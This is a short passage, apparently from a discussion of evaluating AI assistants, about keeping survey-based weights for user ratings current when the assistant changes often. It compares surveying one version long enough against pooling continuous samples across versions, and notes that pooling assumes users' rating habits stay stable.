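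To keep its weights up to date, a company would have to repeat the random follow-up as the assistant changes. It could keep one version in use long enough to survey that version's users, or survey a small random sample continuously and pool the answers from successive versions. Pooling works only if users' rating habits change little in the time it takes to collect enough answers, and there is little time to check this when a new version comes out every five hours.
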